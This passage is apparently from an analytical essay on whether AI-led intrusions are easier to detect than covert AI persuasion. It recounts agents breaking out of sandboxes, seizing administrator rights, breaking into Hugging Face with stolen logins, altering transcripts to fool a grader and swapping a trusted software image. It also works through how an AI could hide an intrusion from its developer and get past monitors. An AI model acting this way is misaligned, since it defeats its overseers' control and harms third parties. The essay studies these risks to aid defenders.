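Agents did reach some systems that probably weren't meant for visitors. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour investigation by a team from the company Asymmetric Security, which used only public data. The team found that agents had got into staging systems, where an organisation tests changes before releasing them, at the Australian agency, Data USA and the UN's trade and development body. Some of these systems returned data. As far as the investigators know,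 all of it was already public, but they could not rule out access to sensitive data because the records of some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used stronger language, announcing that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. He may have been counting the staging systems, or the government's logs may include access that the public records do not.

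Attribution is firmer for some of these cases than for others. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that the wiki agents were its own. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to the wiki agents through shared targets, methods and timing, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement after Albanese's announcement. Cable and colleagues do not directly link the University of New Mexico case to those agents.

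The evidence for the Education Department is circumstantial. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone could have added that tag, but the methods also match the earlier activity. The researchers do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

Other developers' models have done similar things. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get past a US environmental agency's registration and bot checks. None of these attempts is known to have worked. Transluce also lists activity whose model and operator remain unknown.

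### Why heavy traffic drew so little attention

On 17 June agents sent the Education Department's site more than 200,000 requests, an average of about 2.3 a second over the day. They were apparently trying to find out which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment, a question from a public test of web research.

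Transluce told the department about the attempted hack 100 days later. A spokesperson then said the department had observed no impact on its services. Its staff may have seen the traffic in June and dismissed it, or never looked.

Either would be understandable, because almost all the requests were for statistics that the Education Department publishes for anyone to use, and the hacking attempt among them was crude. At the Canadian archive, 13 of the 899 requests that Cable and colleagues found carried an attack. Software that flags heavy traffic could have raised an alert about the requests to the Education Department, but an analyst who opened it would have seen an enormous number of requests for school data and might reasonably have blamed a badly written program.

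The requests also reached the department through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, so the department saw the archive's address instead of the agents'. Volt Typhoon's hijacked routers hide the source in a similar way, but they keep few records, and their owners rarely examine them. Arquivo.pt and urlquery.net store what passes through them and make much of it public, and outsiders later used this stored material as evidence.

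This is good evidence that AI intrusions leave traces, but it exists partly by chance. The agents used services that publish their records, and apparently made little effort to hide their activity there. An AI system that avoided such services would have left most of its traces in logs that only the targets could read, and many organisations delete such logs within 90 days. By the time Transluce contacted the Education Department, a log kept for 90 days would no longer have contained the entries from 17 June.

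It's also hard to call these agents "hostile". At the Education Department, they were trying to answer a question about school counsellors, and they attempted to hack in as another way of getting the answer. A defender who judged the activity by its purpose would have dismissed it, even though the same attempt by a person would count as an attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before July. According to its technical report on the incident, an agent tried on 8 May to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where OpenAI runs such tasks. The agent's assignment depended on files it could not reach. In the following days, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden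 internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software store until it failed. Responders then found that agents had obtained administrator rights over the store and created an account to keep those rights. The responders took the store offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how important the notes were. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

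People at OpenAI noticed the activity at least three times without understanding what it would lead to. In June their explanation was correct, because the agents were taking a hacking test, which is supposed to produce scans and attacks. The record of normal activity in such an environment is full of hostile-looking events, so it is a poor baseline for detecting an unauthorised attack.

From 10 July the agents collected Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online. They used these valid accounts and flaws in the company's systems to run their own commands on one of its servers on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level control in several parts of its infrastructure. They ran code on 41 servers in all and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They sent instructions to the hacked servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face,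 so a search for connections to unfamiliar addresses could have missed this traffic.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days is quick compared with the two-week median for intrusions Mandiant investigates, but the agents had done most of the damage in the first two days.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the attack when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which came from agents attacking OpenAI's own machines. Those machines had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken two of those logins and that it had already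 replaced them for that reason. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

Attribution took four days from the announcement, compared with months in the SolarWinds case. This was partly luck, because the alert that led to the answer was about something else. It also helped that OpenAI, which was running the agents, kept detailed records and was willing to share what it found. If hackers had been running the agents, or if the agents had copied themselves to machines beyond OpenAI's control, Hugging Face would have had to rely mainly on its own logs.

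METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an AI developer's records can reveal about an attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, which is more direct evidence of intent than anyone investigating Volt Typhoon has published.

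But the agents had also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they tried to trick the program that scored the test. They wrongly assumed that it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. METR found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure is a minimum, because METR could count only the alterations it detected. Christiano had described falsified logs in 2023 as something a future AI system might produce, and the agents produced them in a real incident.

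### Tests of skill without defenders

The agents of spring and summer 2026 were often clumsy, and newer models are better at breaking in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

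The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At these prices an attacker could afford to attack many targets, and having more victims normally makes it more likely that somebody will notice. But the models built and repaired their own tools during the tests. If an AI intruder made new tools for each victim, then, as with BRICKSTORM, file fingerprints from one victim would not help the next detect the intrusion.

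The tests were meant to show whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They do not measure how well the models hide. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It also had no real users, so an intruder had no harmless activity to hide among, and no false alarms would bury real ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In a real company, a defender would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run.

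Such a test also gives a model little reason to avoid detection. AISI acknowledged that its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. A model that sets off many alerts under these conditions might behave differently if alerts counted against it.

The security company Irregular did score evasion, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 52% of the evasion exercises, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting flaws rose more, from 85% to 100%. This suggests that AI models have recently improved faster at breaking in than at hiding, although the scores come from one company and cover separate exercises, not a whole intrusion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets. AISI's later result suggests the opposite, but the setup mistake makes the two hard to compare.

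In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, the type used in the SolarWinds intrusion, in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reported a similar incident outside a simulation. According to the company, in July 2026 an agent taking a hacking test replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal store with one it controlled. Any machine that requested the original could have received the replacement under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, but the substitution began on 9 July, ten days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

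### AI tools that the victim already trusts

An intruder could also take over an AI tool that the victim's staff use, which would extend the problem of living off the land. If the water company gave its employees an AI assistant that reads files and runs commands, the assistant's log might look the same whether an employee or an intruder with that employee's login gave the instructions. Staff would also expect the assistant to open many files quickly, so a burst of activity would be a weaker sign of an intrusion than it would be from a person's account.

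### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders also use AI, and the clearest examples so far come from investigations that were already under way. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse data from the espionage campaign and mapped the operation in ten days. METR had more extremely long transcripts than three people could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. It warned that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI has used its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses.

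These examples show that AI can speed up the work after somebody has raised an alarm, but they are weaker evidence that it helps raise the alarm sooner. The best support for that is still Google's detector, which found more attacks with fewer false alarms after learning from analysts' past decisions, but Google tested it on human activity.

Defenders have also had trouble getting help from AI models, which often refuse questions about malware because people studying it ask many of the same questions as people writing it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests. It is not yet clear how much sooner this will help them find intruders.

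AI developers can detect an attack by reading an AI intruder's reasoning while it works, which no defender can do with a human intruder. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It had left them out of the hacking tests to measure what the models could do, and it now plans to monitor the reasoning of agents in its research systems as well. Such a monitor could have caught the agents in July while they were still discussing the attack. It would be less reliable against agents that can alter their own transcripts, as some of these did.

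## How far hidden intrusion resembles hidden persuasion

Intruders have stayed in networks for years by behaving like the people who belong there. That suggests an argument against the idea that hacking would expose an AI system while persuasion would not:

1. Stealthy intruders use permitted tools and trusted channels.
2. Persuaders use ordinary speech, which is also permitted and often reaches people through someone they trust.
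3. In both cases, each act looks normal by itself.
4. Hidden intrusion and hidden persuasion are therefore about equally hard to spot.

The argument's claim about intruders is true of the quietest part of an intrusion, but seldom of the whole. Volt Typhoon used valid accounts, but it often got in by exploiting flaws in firewalls, and the SolarWinds and BRICKSTORM intruders relied on backdoors. Even a login with a stolen password is permitted only in the sense that the system accepts it, because the company gave permission only to the employee.

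Covert persuaders, too, often need more than ordinary speech, because they have to hide who is speaking. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 34 accounts and more than 1,500 comments. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a false identity or experience. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), a post by the forum's moderators, the AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others.

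The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers told them. Individual comments evidently looked normal. Jaidka and Ahmed later found that the comments as a group differed from human ones, with more appeals to authority, more outside sources and more open disagreement. But they already knew which comments were the AI's, so their result doesn't show that a moderator could have picked them out.

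Even if every act looks normal, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. A normal appearance makes an act hard to notice, but someone who does notice it may still be able to find out what it was, prove it to others and look for more cases. Intrusion and persuasion differ much more in these later steps than in how hard they are to notice.

### Breaking a rule and breaking none

FireEye's staff confirmed that the company had been breached by asking an employee whether he had registered a second device. He could answer yes or no, and they didn't need to know what the intruder wanted. Similarly, analysts who find code in a software update can ask the software's maker whether its programmers wrote it.

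Persuasion often can't be checked the way an intrusion can. If an AI adviser tells a politician that a colleague is disloyal, someone can at least check whether that is true. But if the AI mentions only true facts that make the colleague look bad, a complete record of the conversation would contain no false statement and no forbidden act.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates manipulation from persuasion partly by whether the speaker hides their intentions or exploits weaknesses in the listener's judgement. By that standard, the same sentence could be honest advice or manipulation, depending on who says it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software that monitors AI systems for manipulation must define it, and that restricting manipulation would probably also limit useful educational and commercial applications.

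*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a chatbot a secret instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", to argue for or against universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Anyone who read the instruction would have known what the chatbot was doing. But its replies contained only a sentence or two about UBI, in conversations about subjects such as jobs or taxes, and an ordinary chatbot might have written the same. If an AI system had acquired its own aim during training, there would be no such instruction to find, and investigators would have to infer the aim from the system's reasoning or from a pattern across many conversations.

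Some persuasion breaks a clear rule. The Reddit forum bans undisclosed AI content, so once the moderators had the list of accounts, they could say that every comment broke the rule and didn't need to judge whether any was manipulative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to it. Any of them could have exposed the institute as easily as FireEye's employee exposed the intruder.

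Conversely, some misuse of computers breaks no rule about access. Suppose the water company puts an AI system in charge of its network and gives it an administrator's account. A record of the system logging in wouldn't be evidence of misuse, because the login was allowed. Investigators would have to show that the system used its access for a purpose the company hadn't approved, which is almost as hard as showing that advice was manipulative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did break a rule about access, because they used other people's logins. An AI system might not need to break such a rule to misuse computers it already runs, and hacking most resembles persuasion in that case.

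### Searching for other cases

Like many intrusions, campaigns that use false identities leave traces that other people can search for. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two such campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared over roughly 15 months, longer than the SolarWinds backdoor stayed secret.

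Each editor saw only an apparent freelancer with an article to sell. But once someone knows that a journalist doesn't exist, any editor can search for the name, as a security team would search for an indicator of compromise. Public persuasion can also leave a better record than an intrusion, because the articles may stay online for years, often longer than companies keep their logs.

The Russian campaign was harder to recognise from its published work. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Using honest workers instead of fake ones resembles living off the land. Much of what the centre published was their original research, so a reader who checked a paper might have found nothing wrong with it.

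*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped connect Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. Unlike readers and editors, OpenAI could see the operators' side of the campaign, much as Anthropic could see the hackers' side of the espionage it detected in 2025.

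Some false claims from the Russian campaign had spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, but as far as OpenAI's account shows, the people who rejected them hadn't traced them to the operation. Similarly, Reddit had apparently removed about 20 of the experiment's accounts for breaking its terms of service, since the moderators' announcement lists 13 others as still active. Yet 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company said it didn't know the experiment was happening. In both cases, as with SolarWinds, people had dealt with parts of the operation without recognising the whole.

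Better AI could remove some of these traces. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. Accounts run by these agents might not share the repeated phrases and schedules that expose cruder ones. They would still have to work towards a common goal, which could create a detectable pattern. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components already exist but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

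Private conversations are harder for outsiders to check, because usually only the user and the AI company have the record. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by sending them the same questions over time and comparing the answers. This might have exposed their own chatbot. In simulated conversations that gave it an opening to argue its assigned side, one of its two underlying models did so in 45 of 60 and the other in 53 of 60. Asking the chatbot about its instructions would have been less useful, since one of the models did not disclose them when asked.

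An audit would probably miss an AI system that manipulated only one politician and gave everyone else normal answers. The Notepad++ attackers hid in the same way, by sending the genuine update to nearly every user. But the politician could show an investigator only the advice they received, with no equivalent of the malicious file on a Notepad++ victim's computer.

Records and proof also have limited value if they come too late. Investigators established how NotPetya had spread, but its victims still had to rebuild their computers. An election result based on a lie is similarly hard to undo, even if someone later proves who told the lie.

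### How much covert persuasion achieves

A route to power can be well hidden but too weak to matter. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

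| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a UBI proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Typical length of the argument about UBI | 54 words | 212 words |

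Measured in standard deviations, which show how much people's answers normally vary, the open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion and was about twelve times as noticeable. In this experiment, hiding the persuasion reduced its effect almost as much as it reduced suspicion. The ratios are rough because the covert effects were so small. The margin of error on the 1-point change runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

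Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also too brief to persuade people much. Among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

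The participants had some sense of what was happening. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, they rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it just as much and used it about as often. They also knew that the study might expose them to persuasive material, so people outside a study might notice less.

Chatbots can persuade people who are willing to talk to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The Zurich accounts also had willing listeners, since the forum's users ask for opposing arguments. Elsewhere, a persuader has to find such listeners or risk raising the subject uninvited. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white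 genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this quickly became news.

Other forms of covert influence may be much stronger than the one Velez and colleagues tested. The international report lists a study in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points after five minutes, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. In another study, 108 people worked on realistic tasks involving long documents, and an AI system that tried to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 points. Both systems were already helping with the task, so they didn't have to wait for a chance to influence people.

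An AI adviser to a politician would be in that position every day. It also wouldn't need to change the politician's general opinions. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it may be enough to convince people of something slightly outside the normal range, such as that a trusted colleague is working against them. The UBI experiment gives little evidence of how well that would work.

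Hiding also limits what intruders can do, which is why the ones at FireEye were active for only a few hours at a time. But an intruder can gain control of a whole network through one unnoticed login, while a single unnoticed remark about UBI changes almost nothing. Intruders can also build up access and use it all at once, as the NotPetya attackers did.

The closest thing a persuader can build up is trust, by giving good advice for months before giving bad advice once. The evidence that this helps is weak. In the UBI experiment, people who already trusted the chatbot changed their views somewhat more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

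### What would carry over to an AI intruder

An AI system could be as patient as Volt Typhoon in the sense that it wouldn't get bored or change jobs. But its developer might replace it within months, so a long intrusion would need either a copy outside the developer's control or a later model that would continue it. The agents that flooded the Education Department's website weren't patient.

An AI system that still works for its developer also has to hide from the developer, which slows it down. Suppose an intrusion takes 10,000 hours of skilled human work, and 100 copies of a system each work five times as fast as a person. Working full time, they would finish in 20 hours. If they spent only 1% of their time on it, so that nobody noticed a drop in their normal work, they would need

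10,000 / (100 × 5 × 0.01) = 2,000 hours

or about 12 weeks. That is still quick compared with many human espionage campaigns. An AI system might therefore avoid suspicious bursts of activity without needing years, although the developer would have those 12 weeks to find it.

The habit of choosing few victims may be harder for an AI system to copy. The SolarWinds intruders could ignore thousands of customers because they wanted information from about 100 organisations. An AI system trying to take over a country would probably need to control many systems, run by organisations with different defenders. All of those intrusions would have to stay hidden until it was ready, because defenders who discovered one early could find the rest.

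Breaking into one product that manages thousands of networks, like SolarWinds' Orion, could replace thousands of separate break-ins, although the intruder could also lose access to all those networks at once if the maker fixed it. An attacker may also need fewer systems than it seems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups using AI to seize power, points out that some coups have needed only a few battalions, when those could stop other forces from intervening. It suggests that hackers might take over military robots in the same way. But people would notice such a takeover as it happened, so it would depend on hiding the access rather than the effect.

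Exploiting trust is the feature of these intrusions most likely to carry over to AI-led attacks. Customers install a supplier's update whether a person or an AI system has tampered with it. People may also come to trust AI systems, for instance by letting them approve each other's code.

However, most human intruders never faced AI monitoring. AI monitors could read an AI intruder's reasoning and examine alerts that analysts have no time for. Because attacks are rare, most alarms would still be false, but checking them would cost less. If the water company's detector raised 5,000 false alarms a day and an AI monitor could check each one for ten cents, checking them all would cost $500 a day.

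This would help only if the monitor made different mistakes from the detector and the intruder couldn't do what some of OpenAI's agents did and falsify what the monitor read. A monitor built from the same model as the intruder might share its blind spots or even help it. Monitoring also helps defenders more against hacking than against persuasion, because a monitor can look for an unauthorised login, but to recognise manipulation it would need a definition of manipulation, which people still haven't agreed on.

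### Plans that combine hacking and persuasion

Treating hacking and persuasion as alternatives is somewhat artificial, because an AI system could use both. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a takeover that includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access or information. It cites Anthropic's report on the AI-run hacking campaign, in which the hackers deceived Claude.

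Attackers already persuade people to get access, as the Axios and XZ Utils cases show, and AI can reduce the work this takes. The international report reproduces an email that an AI model wrote to an AI security expert, based on a profile that AI had also compiled. The email praises the expert's recent paper and offers a research collaboration, with a link. The expert would have little reason to find this strange, since academics get similar emails from real colleagues.

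Persuasion could also protect an intrusion after someone has noticed it. FireEye's check worked because the employee answered honestly. An intruder who controlled his messages could have answered for him. An intruder might also have persuaded him to vouch for the second device by telling him it was part of a secret security test.

Access to computers can in turn make persuasion more effective. An AI system that could read the politician's email would know whom the politician already distrusted and which accusations would be believable. With access to the chief of staff's account, it could send the evidence itself. Governments already use related methods. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) reports Google's finding that Russian influence campaigns often coincide with espionage, data-wiping attacks and "hack-and-leak" operations, in which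 hackers steal documents and publish them. The combination also makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

Combining hacking with persuasion can make a plan easier or harder to spot, depending on how much each helps to hide the other. Suppose defenders have a 30% chance of noticing a hack and a 10% chance of noticing the persuasion that accompanies it. If these chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%, so adding persuasion makes the plan riskier for the attacker. But if a persuaded employee lets the intruder in, and the chance of noticing the hack falls to 10%, the combined chance is only 19%.

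Discovering either the intrusion or the persuasion could lead defenders to the other, though discovering the intrusion would probably do so more often. If the politician's staff found an intruder in the chief of staff's account, they would have good reason to recheck every message sent from it, including those accusing the adviser of disloyalty. But if they only doubted the accusation, they might argue about the adviser for weeks before anyone thought to check the account.
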